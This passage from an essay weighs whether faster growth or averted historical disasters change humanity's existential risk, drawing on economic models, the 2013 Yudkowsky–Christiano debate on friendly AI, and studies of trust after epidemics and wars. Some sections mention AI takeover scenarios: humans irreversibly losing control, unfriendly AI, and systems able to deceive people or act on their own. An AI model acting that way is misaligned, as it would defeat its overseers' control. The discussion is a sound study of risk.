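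The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner generalise this example in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They assume that the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology passes through each level once, so one can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year. If technology advances at a speed of Ȧ units per year, each unit takes 1 ÷ Ȧ years. The total is therefore:

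X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ Ȧ dA

Because speed is in the denominator, passing through any level faster reduces the risk from that level and does not change the risk from other levels. The invented figures below show the effect of doubling the pace.

| Level of technology | Yearly risk | Years at this level | Risk added | Years at twice the pace | Risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.02% | 50 | 1% | 25 | 0.5% |
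| Middle | 0.1% | 50 | 5% | 25 | 2.5% |
| Late | 0.2% | 50 | 10% | 25 | 5% |
| Safe | 0 | All later years | 0 | All later years | 0 |
| Total | | | 16% | | 8% |

Doubling the pace raises the chance of survival from about 85% to 92%. But people living at the time might think it was a mistake, because the faster history is riskier at first. After 60 years, it has accumulated a risk of 5%, compared with 2% for the slower one. The slower history's accumulated risk doesn't exceed the faster one's until year 110. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, a commenter noticed the same pattern in one of its graphs, where faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the next 100 years.

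The result also depends on technology eventually becoming safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain at any pace, though acceleration can make it come sooner. A society that stopped forever at the early level in the table could expect to last about 5,000 years, compared with 500 at the late level. This resembles Ord's case of an endogenous end, in which faster progress only shortens the future.

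One exception is that a lasting speed-up can make survival possible if yearly risk falls as technology improves, but too slowly for total risk over time to stay finite. For example, if yearly risk is proportional to 1 ÷ A, where A is the level of technology, total risk grows without limit when A grows in proportion to time but stays finite when A grows with the square of time.

### Why risk might fall as people get richer

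The calculation so far does not explain why advanced technology should become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has raised the risk until now, speeding it up means acting on the "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They therefore add a second model, in which society can pay for safety.

In this model, people could consume everything that their technology allows, but they choose to consume only a share x of it. They give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous processes, for example, or by paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is:

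δ = δ̄ × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the yearly risk if people consume everything they can. If they keep consumption at the old level instead, x falls to a half and the yearly risk becomes 2 × ¼, or half what it was. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so people can always lower the risk by spending all the gains from growth on safety.

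A planner then chooses x to maximise people's welfare, giving less weight to later years. When people are poor, an additional dollar of consumption is worth a lot to them, so they give up nothing for safety and the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, additional consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose. Past a certain point they start to give up some consumption for safety, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economists' idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country grows richer.

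Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ = 1.5, a dollar is worth about a third as much to people who are twice as rich. If γ is greater than 1, the yearly risk falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain, because the planner keeps valuing further consumption too highly for the risk to fall that fast.

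One simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set today's yearly risk at 0.1%, and the risk peaks around 2049. The chance of survival from 2024 onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. These numbers aren't forecasts, because they chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see.

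With the simulation's parameters, the yearly risk after the peak eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak. Meanwhile, the share of potential output that people consume shrinks by about 1.2% a year, so their consumption grows by 0.8% a year although technology grows by 2%. The chance of survival therefore depends mostly on whether societies would keep giving up a growing share of their potential output for centuries.

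In the model, faster future growth lowers risk even before it arrives. People who expect a richer future have more reason to protect it, so they pay for more safety now.

### When speed doesn't help

In both models, everything relevant to safety either speeds up with technology or responds to it through policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety policies and tools get better each year regardless of technology. The hazard rate is A<sub>t</sub> × (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup>, where t is time and the second factor represents these improvements.

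If technology grows as (1 + t)<sup>0.5</sup>, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If it grows as (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup>, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. A medieval disaster probably wouldn't cause such a lasting change of pace, but a one-time shift in timing can also raise the risk. With t in years, giving the slower technology a six-year head start raises cumulative risk from 2 to about 3.3, and the chance of survival falls below 4%. The size of this effect depends on the invented formula, but the example shows how the third premise could be true. Averting a plague could lower humanity's chances of survival if it brought dangerous technology forward and left safety on its old schedule.

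Clancy's worst case has the same structure. In it, the defence against engineered pathogens arrives at the same time however fast science advances. Better-run science therefore starts the dangerous period sooner but doesn't end it sooner, so each year gained in science adds about a year of exposure. The expected harm from that year is 140 times as large on the specialists' forecasts of extinction as on the superforecasters'. By contrast, his limit on ordinary harm is fairly generous, since 0.15% of today's population is some 12 million additional deaths a year.

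Clancy also sees some support for the optimistic side. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, he concludes that societies in standard economic models increasingly put safety before growth, and that these models seem consistent with the data.

Transition risk is a separate problem for the case for faster progress. If humanity must carry out ten dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 90.4%, whether they take ten years or a thousand. Skipping the last experiment would improve that chance, but delaying it would not. A plague delays the experiments without cancelling them, so averting it would not change the chance of survival in this case.

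Speed could still matter if running several experiments at once is more or less dangerous than running them in sequence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly risk vary with the pace of development raised to a power, ζ. The table shows the effect, before any change in policy, of doubling the pace on a path that would otherwise carry a cumulative risk of 10%.

| Effect of the faster pace on yearly risk | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
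|---|---|---|
| None (pure state risk, ζ = 0) | 5% | 95.1% |
| Doubles (ζ = 1) | 10% | 90.5% |
| Quadruples (ζ = 2) | 20% | 81.9% |

The last result can reverse if a planner is already paying for safety, because a burst of dangerous experiments makes each dollar of safety spending more useful. With the simulation's values of β and γ, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 5, rather than below 1. But this depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases does. Protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model is in no sense a thorough study of transition risk.

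If both kinds of risk exist, the safest pace may lie between the slowest and the fastest. For example, suppose progress runs at m times today's pace, and cumulative risk is 10% ÷ m from staying at dangerous levels plus 2.5% × m from developing technology quickly. The total is then over 21% at half today's pace, 12.5% at today's pace, 10% at twice today's pace and 12.5% at four times today's pace.

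The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* puts more emphasis on this safest pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below it, faster development makes people richer and lowers cumulative risk. A business commentary, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), quotes their explanation that transition risk can make the safest pace finite, but that any state risk keeps it above zero. A positive safest pace could still be slower than today's, so 2PM goes too far in taking this as a case against "braking". In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warned that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

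### The date of the disaster

In 1350 nobody could have destroyed humanity, so the man-made hazard rate was practically zero. A six-year delay then would have postponed the dangerous period by six years. Humanity would still pass through each dangerous level of technology at the same pace, so if risk depends only on technology, the man-made part of cumulative risk would hardly change.

Natural risk does build up during those six years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 per year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. This bound is almost nine times as strict as the one Ord drew from the fossil record. At that rate, six years add at most 6 ÷ 870,000, or about 0.0007%. Even the 14-year delay that a slower recovery from the Black Death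 might have caused adds at most 0.0016%.

In this model, averting the plague makes humanity very slightly more likely to survive. The direction of this effect matters more here than its size, because it makes the third premise false for a medieval disaster that only shifts later history.

The same delay adds far more risk today. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, six more years at the present level of technology add about 0.6%, roughly 870 times the bound on natural risk. A disaster that destroyed existing technology would be worse still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialisation and biological hazards again.

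Their simulation begins in 1949, so it can give a rough idea of the cost of a similar setback.

| Event | Additional exposure | Cumulative risk added |
|---|---|---|
| Six-year delay in 1350 | Six years of natural risk | At most 0.0007% |
| Six-year delay today | Six years at 0.1% a year | About 0.6% |
| Return to the technology of 1949 | The 75 years from 1949 to 2024 again | About 4% |

The return to 1949 would lower the simulated chance of survival from 65% to about 62%. This assumes that people repeat the same progress at the same speed and with the same luck on average. Survivors who remembered the first nuclear age might handle the second one better, or they might be more desperate and less willing to cooperate.

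Whether a setback raises or lowers total risk depends on whether technology later catches up. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a forum critique of Aschenbrenner's earlier model, notes that in that model a temporary slump followed by a full recovery to the old path lowers risk, while a temporary boom raises it. Suppose a disaster today leaves technology six years behind its old path for 20 years, after which it catches up completely. In the newer simulation, technology and yearly risk are both about 11% lower during that time, which lowers total risk by roughly 0.3%. A lasting six-year delay would have raised it by 0.6%.

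In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum participant asked whether acceleration would still make sense for a society much further from the peak of risk. Such a society is safe for now, so it may not want to hurry towards danger. In the model, waiting doesn't help, because the society still has to go through the whole dangerous stretch later. But if survival is very unlikely, waiting at least lets more people live before that stretch begins. The participant thought the case for acceleration probably fails if the peak is high enough.

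Wars fit the model badly. If the Second World War brought the atomic bomb forward by ten years without bringing forward the end of the nuclear danger, it added ten years of exposure. At an illustrative risk of 0.1% a year, that comes to about 1%. The formula for passing through each level faster doesn't apply, because the war rearranged the levels. So averting the war could have made humanity safer, even if general progress also improves safety.

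### Is there a safe period ahead?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a brief "time of perils" that will end in lasting safety. Those who think present risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. But future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning we should expect risk to rise.

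The length of the dangerous period also matters a great deal. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two centuries, 11% for ten, and about one in 70,000 for fifty. With 25% faster progress, ten dangerous centuries would become eight, and the chance would rise from 11% to 17%. If the danger lasted fifty centuries, the same speedup would barely help.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects to the version Aschenbrenner published in 2020 on several grounds. In that model, the risk comes from producing consumer goods. This makes sense for climate change, but people who fear extinction mostly worry about artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens, which depend on technology rather than on how much people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands his criticism.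 Its hazard rate does rise with the level of technology, so this objection is much weaker against it.

A harder objection to answer is Thorstad's point that safety technology can create risks of its own. More workers alone can't remove the danger from asteroids, because people need a way to deflect them. But a tool that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such tools would be a bad idea. The newer model's assumption that β is greater than α rules this problem out. If safety measures were too weak to offset new dangers, neither faster nor slower growth would help. People could survive only by letting their consumption fall to nothing, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as another way of destroying civilisation.

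The forum critics make a related point about Aschenbrenner's earlier model, which uses two fixed numbers for how strongly consumption raises risk and how strongly safety spending lowers it. In reality, both effects could change as new technologies appear. If today's safety measures are weak and later ones are strong, someone who measured their effect now could wrongly conclude that humanity was doomed. The critics, who consulted Trammell, thought the model should change people's views only a little. One of the strongest objections they listed was that risk will actually depend on the order of inventions, how dangerous each one is, and how stable important institutions are. They thought this objection pointed to something important, but didn't necessarily agree with all of it.

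The critics did defend one argument for growth that needs few assumptions. Suppose growth is inevitable and either always raises risk or always lowers it, but nobody knows which. If it always raises risk, humanity is doomed anyway, so people might as well speed growth up in the hope that it lowers risk. The argument leaves out the value of the time before the end, since being doomed in 10,000 years is better than in 1,000. They also accepted that the effect of growth might change direction, in which case the argument doesn't apply.

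### One planner or many governments

Perhaps the most serious objection came from a commenter on the forum critique, who thought that modeling the world with a single planner "is assuming away approximately all of the problem". That planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, because it would have nobody to fight. It would also have prepared properly for a coronavirus pandemic after seeing the damage from SARS. Real governments take risks with everyone's survival because they fear falling behind a rival, and getting richer doesn't necessarily reduce that fear.

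A commenter in the same discussion argued that short-sightedness matters more than rivalry. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, it might pay about ten times as much to reduce existential risk. If it cared only about people within its borders but gave future generations full weight, it might pay many times more than that. The commenter was also more worried about companies carelessly pursuing profit than about arms races.

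The first commenter answered that caring about the distant future could make rivalry worse. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists recommended preventive war because they feared totalitarian rule would last indefinitely. By contrast, if today's governments could make binding agreements, even a fairly selfish concern for people now alive would justify spending a great deal on safety.

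Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, but think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. This defence is reasonable when a disaster changes only the pace of growth, but weaker for a war, which can change how many nuclear powers there are and how much they trust one another. A model with one planner cannot represent those changes.

### Newer models of artificial intelligence

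Recent economic work has moved from growth in general to races between companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner. But the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at a certain cutoff, because more resources also change how firms divide their effort between speed and safety. Earlier arrival therefore does not by itself show that the risk has increased.

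In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) study how much to spend on preventing catastrophe, not how fast progress should be. They conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety, and that current efforts are too small. Someone could accept both conclusions whether or not they thought faster growth was dangerous.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to a pause in AI development. He takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's example, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. That corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386.

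In Gan's model, slowing down without doing any safety research makes things worse, because people spend longer with dangerous systems and still take every dangerous step. But if safety research continues during a 12-month pause at the start, the risk falls. Waiting adds only 0.018 to cumulative risk, because the first systems are not very dangerous, and what researchers learn during the pause cuts the later risk from 1.386 to 0.493. The total is about 0.51, which means a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Gan set the productivity of safety research to make the result match the AI Futures Project's own figure of 40%, so the calculation illustrates how a pause could work but doesn't test whether it would.

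The same pause would be much more dangerous later. Near the end of the 18 months, the yearly risk is so high that a one-month pause adds nearly 0.6 to the total, over 30 times as much as a year-long pause at the start. A delay in 1350 would have added less risk than either, but nobody was then researching nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, so the extra years could not have advanced that research. The delay could have helped only if something else that protects people, such as better government, had kept improving while technology was delayed.

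## Whether safeguards keep pace with faster technology

A richer, less damaged world may develop dangerous technology sooner than one set back by a disaster. Whether it is less prepared for that technology depends on how much sooner it also develops safeguards.

In the earlier example, a 25% faster pace cuts preparation time from 100 years to 80, but safety researchers who also work 25% faster still do 100 years' worth of work. If they work only 12.5% faster, they do 80 × 1.125 = 90 years' worth, and if they don't speed up at all, they do 80. In 2013, a group of people worried about artificial intelligence argued at length over which of these cases was most realistic.

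### Insights that have to wait for one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013) that safety work would fall behind. "FAI" stands for friendly AI, a very capable system whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky had grown up thinking economic growth was plainly good, and he still thought so for a future of steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on whether people built friendly or unfriendly AI first.

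He thought the most likely reason for failure was that friendly AI needs a long chain of theory. Researchers would have to understand how a system can rewrite itself repeatedly without changing its goals, and perhaps also how to give it the right goals. Each insight has to wait for the one before, whereas the builders of unfriendly AI could work in parallel and make up for missing insights with computing power.

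Suppose a safe design needs 20 insights in sequence, and each takes five years however many people work on it. An unsafe design needs 10,000 person-years of work, which any number of people can share. With 100 people working on the unsafe design, both are ready in year 100. If growth raises that number to 125, the unsafe design is ready in year 80, when the safety researchers have only 16 of their 20 insights.

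Yudkowsky expected some readers to reply that growth also funds safety research and produces more brilliant people to do it. He answered that it does the same for the rest of AI research, which was mostly leading towards unfriendly AI. He would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

Real safety research is unlikely to be purely serial. One participant pointed out that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that seems sequential. If 25% more people could speed up half of the work on each insight, each would take 4.5 years (2.5 + 2) instead of five, and the researchers would have almost 18 insights by year 80. Another participant thought that chip research already had about as much money as it could use, while safety research had very little. In that case, the same percentage increase in funding could do more for safety than for computing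 power.

Yudkowsky also asked whether people would have been better or worse placed to build friendly AI if the developments of 1913–2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that they had the technology of 2013 in 2003. This is close to asking about a twentieth century with fewer disasters. He thought this question was much subtler than whether a poorer world would be wiser.

Whether safeguards would have kept pace depends partly on which technologies would have come sooner. One participant imagined that Charles Babbage had finished his Analytical Engine, the programmable calculating machine he designed in the nineteenth century. People would then have started programming much earlier, and might have been discussing AI safety when their computers were no better than those of the 1970s. This early start on the theory would have helped if dangerous AI still required faster machines.

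### Five claims and their odds

The commenter Paul Christiano thought the argument was less than 1% likely to be right. He counted five claims that all had to be true, and he didn't see how anyone could give any of them more than an even chance. If each had an even chance, the whole argument would have about a 3% chance of being right. Yudkowsky objected to how Christiano had divided the argument and gave his own odds.

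| Christiano's claim | Yudkowsky's odds in favour | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly | 5:1 to 10:1 | 83–91% |
| This will happen soon, and relevant work has begun | Irrelevant | – |
| The outcome depends on a theory of stable goals, and that theory is hard mainly because it is serial | 2:1 to 4:1 (two claims taken together) | 67–80% |
| Growth now makes work on AI noticeably more parallel | 10:1 or better | 91% or more |

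Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives roughly 50–66%, at least fifty times Christiano's figure. They disagreed about the individual claims and about how to divide them. Yudkowsky thought the second claim didn't matter, because even 80 years wouldn't have made him confident that there was enough time.

Another participant looked for research on whether splitting up a claim misleads people. In one experiment, people asked about death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" gave a higher probability than people asked about death from "natural causes". Doctors made the same mistake. This shows that dividing a question changes the answer, but it doesn't show which form of the question gives the better answer.

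Christiano also thought the effect would be tiny. He guessed that if the whole story were true, a 1% boost to productivity lasting one year would make the future 0.002% worse. With a 1% chance that the story is true, the expected loss is 0.00002%, or one part in five million. He expected the benefit from a lower risk of war alone to be several orders of magnitude larger. Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about the direction of the effect, and that it wasn't obvious that moderately slower growth leads to world wars.

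Christiano thought the case for slow growth depended on one specific picture of how people would make AI safe, in which they had to complete a long theory first. There might instead be several approaches to AI, some safe and some not. He compared the argument to claiming that adding engineers to a dam project makes them less likely to understand the dam, because one of them might stumble on a crude way to build it. Yudkowsky could answer that an AI developer might profit from finishing an unsafe system first, whereas nobody profits from finishing an unsafe dam first. The comparison still shows that adding workers doesn't automatically favour the careless method.

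For older disasters, Christiano's most relevant question was whether economic progress in 1600 mattered mainly because it made AI research more parallel. He thought the earlier the progress, the more its indirect effects would outweigh that one. If averting the Black Death only changed when later events happened, it would have added no parallel work to AI research. Yudkowsky's argument applies much better to growth that changes the pace while people are building AI.

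### What growth leaves behind

Christiano's case for growth started from the idea that it speeds up some things more than others. People use greater productivity to get more of what they want, including better education, better government and more science. Growth doesn't speed up ageing, disease or natural disasters. Wars, accidents and the exhaustion of resources may speed up somewhat, but less than deliberate work does. He therefore expected faster growth to help, as long as people are mostly trying to do good things.

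In the earlier example, suppose a major war breaks out once every 50 years on average, whatever the state of technology. In the original history, people can expect two wars in the 100 years before the danger arrives. If technology moves 25% faster and wars don't become more frequent, the danger arrives after 80 years, and they can expect 1.6 wars. If wars also come 12.5% more often, they can expect 1.8. In both cases they reach the dangerous technology after fewer wars, and if safety work has kept up fully, they are no less prepared.

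Yudkowsky asked for a specific case in which this would help with AI. Christiano described someone who has to decide whether to switch on a risky system or wait, and who rightly waits because people are better educated and aren't in the middle of a war. Yudkowsky doubted that growth would produce these conditions. He argued that people would face the decision at the same stage of science, but after more parallel work and less time for deep thought. Christiano replied that if everything became 1% more efficient, people would get 1% more education over their lives, because they wouldn't age any faster.

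Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't settle whether safeguards would keep pace with faster technology, partly because they expected AI to develop differently. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's system might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, and that the outcome would then depend on how far safety theory had advanced by that moment. Christiano gave this scenario a small probability, but thought that education and peace would improve the outcome even if it happened.

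MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also start from unequal speed-ups in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but they worry about human thought and institutions falling behind. They imagine fitting the technological and political changes of 1925–2025 into ten years. In this scenario, scientists discover fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

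If people's thinking had also sped up tenfold, the 31 hours would have been as good as 13 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare events speeding up without faster thinking to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also have fixed schedules. The American drug regulator, for instance, had to give at least 15 days' notice before its vaccine advisers met, and they discussed the first COVID vaccine almost a month after its developers announced their trial results.

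Christiano has in mind progress that speeds up relative to the rate of accidents and wars, while MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind progress that speeds up relative to people's ability to make good decisions. Both could happen at once, and the net effect depends on which falls further behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall, only that it would create problems people should prepare for. Their tenfold acceleration is far greater than any that averting a historical disaster could cause. If events had moved 25% faster, the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis would still have lasted more than ten days, and if they had only shifted in time without speeding up, it would have lasted the full thirteen.

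### More people, or more work from each person

Katja Grace accepted for the sake of argument that safety work is more serial, but thought Yudkowsky had drawn the wrong conclusion. She argued that, for an individual researcher, economic growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up. When the economy grows without much population growth, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, and fewer beginners have to learn the subject from scratch. A researcher who works for 40 years and becomes 25% more productive does 50 years' worth of work before she retires.

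This reply depends on the kind of growth. Averting a plague mainly adds people who work in parallel, rather than raising each person's output. Modern medicine does some of both, because it adds people and lets trained researchers live to finish their careers. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of safety research therefore has more reason to worry about a larger population than about higher productivity.

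Wei Dai, who also took part, had assumed that slower growth was better, and explained why with invented numbers. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and people currently do ten units a year on the first and one on the second. Unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years with no growth, or in about 35 if both efforts grow by 5% a year. At the growth rates Yudkowsky had asked about, 1% and 4%, the same formula gives about 69 and 40 years.

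Both efforts grow at the same rate, so in every case safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by that time. Growth therefore doesn't change how far behind they are in Dai's example, but it shortens the time in which something unexpected might rescue them, such as governments or the public taking the problem seriously. Growth might make such a rescue more likely in any given year, but with 5% growth it would have to be nearly three times as likely to make up for the lost time, and Dai didn't think it would be.

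Yudkowsky added that the rescue would most likely come from the movement of people who were trying to do the most good and had begun to worry about AI. That movement was growing faster than the economy. Another participant thought this was the best single argument that growth might be harmful, but expected the movement to speed up somewhat when the economy did. Suppose the movement's membership doubles every four years and the danger is 20 years away. The movement will have grown 32-fold when the danger arrives. If everything else moves 25% faster, the danger arrives in 16 years. By then the movement will have grown only 16-fold at its original rate, or about 23-fold if its growth speeds up by 12.5%.

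Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky which part of the problem was hardest. He thought giving an AI the right goals might be harder than keeping those goals stable. Stability seemed a technical problem, and many technical people could be recruited to work on it. Choosing goals seemed more philosophical, and he saw much less unused talent for that. If he was right, a richer world couldn't solve the problem simply by hiring more people. After reading the discussion, Dai said he hadn't thought enough about growth and should be less certain that slower growth was better. Yudkowsky said much the same of himself, but neither gave up the view.

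### Do disasters start arms races?

The 2013 debate mostly treated growth as smooth. A disaster reduces output, but it also changes how people treat one another, which may have a longer-lasting effect on their ability to control dangerous technology. Brian Tomasik examined this possibility in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013).

Most catastrophes leave survivors. In a 2008 survey that Tomasik cites, by the experts' median estimates, a natural pandemic was 100 times as likely to kill over a billion people as to kill everyone. Tomasik therefore considered the world survivors would face, and argued that the disruption would make war more likely. He also argued that war makes governments develop technology quickly, take risks to get it first and refuse to cooperate. His examples were the American and Soviet bombs and the nuclear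 weapons programmes that resulted from India's conflict with China, Pakistan's defeat by India in 1971 and Israel's wars with its neighbours. He feared that a similar race to build AI would leave little room for caution.

By this reasoning, averting a disaster gives people a better chance of handling dangerous technology even if it arrives sooner. Tomasik also thought that today's world was unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards, so a catastrophe that forced people to start again would be more likely to make things worse than better. This second argument is much weaker for past disasters, because the world he wanted to protect came after the Black Death and two world wars, and nobody knows whether a history without them would have led to a better world.

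In July 2015 Tomasik added a note saying that he had partly changed his mind. He judges outcomes by how much suffering they contain, and he fears that a civilisation spreading through space would create a vast amount of it. He had first hoped that even people who care only about suffering could support efforts to prevent catastrophes, because fewer catastrophes would mean fewer arms races. But he came to think that some catastrophes, such as the deliberate release of an engineered virus, were too likely to kill everyone compared with merely causing chaos. In the survey, an engineered pandemic was only five times as likely to kill a billion people as to kill everyone. He thought preventing extinction could increase suffering, so he stopped supporting work against existential risks other than AI.

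In the note, Tomasik didn't withdraw his claim that disasters make arms races more likely. Someone who wants humanity to survive can accept that claim while rejecting the values behind his change of mind. He also said that even people who concluded that catastrophes improve the distant future should never support them, because so many others care about preventing the immediate harm.

Disasters might also teach people to be careful. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay compares this to inoculation, in which a small harm now prevents a larger one later. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another. In a 1954 experiment at a summer camp, two hostile groups of boys made peace once they faced problems they could solve only together. A disaster that slows the economy may also give people more time to think about new technology before it arrives.

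Tomasik thought the opposite effect was usually stronger. Wars leave grievances that lead to more wars, and he doubted that the Second World War would have happened without the First. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War for much the same reason as the United Nations, but it didn't stop the Second. A poorer world might have more time to think about dangerous technology, but it would also have fewer people with the leisure to do so, and perhaps more hostility between them. He couldn't tell which effect was larger.

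One participant in the 2013 debate argued that slow growth might not bring the delay in dangerous technology that some people hoped for if it came from a new cold war between the United States and China. Such a conflict would hurt both economies but greatly speed up research with military uses.

### Trust after influenza, cooperation after war

In *Epidemics and Trust*, Aassve, Alfani and colleagues asked whether the 1918 influenza pandemic made people trust one another less. Nobody had surveyed Europeans about trust before the pandemic, so the researchers used answers that Americans gave between 1978 and 2018 to a question about whether most people can be trusted.

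Parents pass some of their trust, or lack of it, to their children. So an American whose family left Sweden before 1918 may have inherited some of the trust common there before the pandemic, while one whose family left later may have inherited the attitudes that followed it. Aassve and colleagues used each respondent's year of birth and the number of generations the family had been in America to infer when the family had moved. They then compared the change in trust for each of 18 countries of origin with the number of pandemic deaths there.

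Each additional death per thousand inhabitants was associated with a 1.4 percentage point fall in trust. The fall was larger among descendants of people from countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War. Aassve and colleagues suggest this is because newspapers in neutral countries reported how bad the epidemic was, while wartime censors elsewhere hid it.

The evidence is indirect. It covers few countries, and the families that moved to America after 1918 may have differed from earlier ones for other reasons, such as tighter limits on immigration. It is also of little use for predicting the effects of worse epidemics, because at the Black Death's rate of 400 deaths per thousand, the same relationship would lower trust by 560 percentage points, which is impossible.

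The response to an epidemic may matter as much as the number of deaths. In 1918, hospitals couldn't cope and doctors had no effective treatment. The Red Cross reported that people in rural Kentucky were starving because healthy neighbours were too frightened to go near them. By contrast, Aassve and colleagues cite a study of recent Ebola outbreaks in which effective government action may have raised trust in the authorities, though it had no strong effect on trust between ordinary people. In Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu*, Alfani suggests that a strong and successful response to COVID-19 could have brought people closer together, but calls this highly hypothetical.

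Studies of war give some support to the idea that disasters bring people together. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) combined 16 studies of people who had lived through wars in Africa, Asia and Europe. Those who had experienced more violence tended to join more local groups, take on more community work and, in experiments, share more money with others. The effect did not appear to fade over time.

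The civil war in Sierra Leone, which lasted from 1991 to 2002, provides some of the best evidence on how suffering in a war affects civic participation. It killed more than 50,000 civilians and drove about two million people from their homes. A few years after it ended, researchers surveyed over 10,000 households, 44% of which had lost a member in the war. People from households that had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings than people from other households, and 2.6 points more likely to vote.

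These results come from comparing people within one country, so they can't show whether Sierra Leone as a whole became more cooperative than it would have been in peace. Bauer and colleagues also find some signs that people become more generous mainly towards their own village or group. That could help a country rebuild, but it could also deepen divisions and lead to further wars.

Controlling a dangerous technology usually requires cooperation between rivals. Neighbours in Sierra Leone who repair a road together have learned something useful, but it may not help two governments agree to inspect each other's weapons. The influenza study measured general trust, which seems closer to what such agreements need, and influenza lowered it. On this evidence, averting a disaster is somewhat more likely to improve cooperation between strangers than to weaken it. But the evidence covers a century at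 most, and a medieval plague could affect how people handle AI only if its effect on trust had lasted six centuries.

### A year now and a year in 1350

People who build advanced AI have recently begun to ask for more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to improve their systems more slowly. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make the technology safer. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the general idea, as did Elon Musk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

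Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because AI systems were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's systems can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. In 2013, Yudkowsky instead pictured researchers working out a theory before anyone built the dangerous system. If Amodei is right, the years before capable systems exist are worth much less than Yudkowsky assumed.

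The timing matters even more if the number of safety researchers is growing. In a field that doubles every two years, researchers do as much work in the latest two years as in all the years before. An extra two years would therefore double the total work if they came at the end, but add nothing if they came before the field existed.

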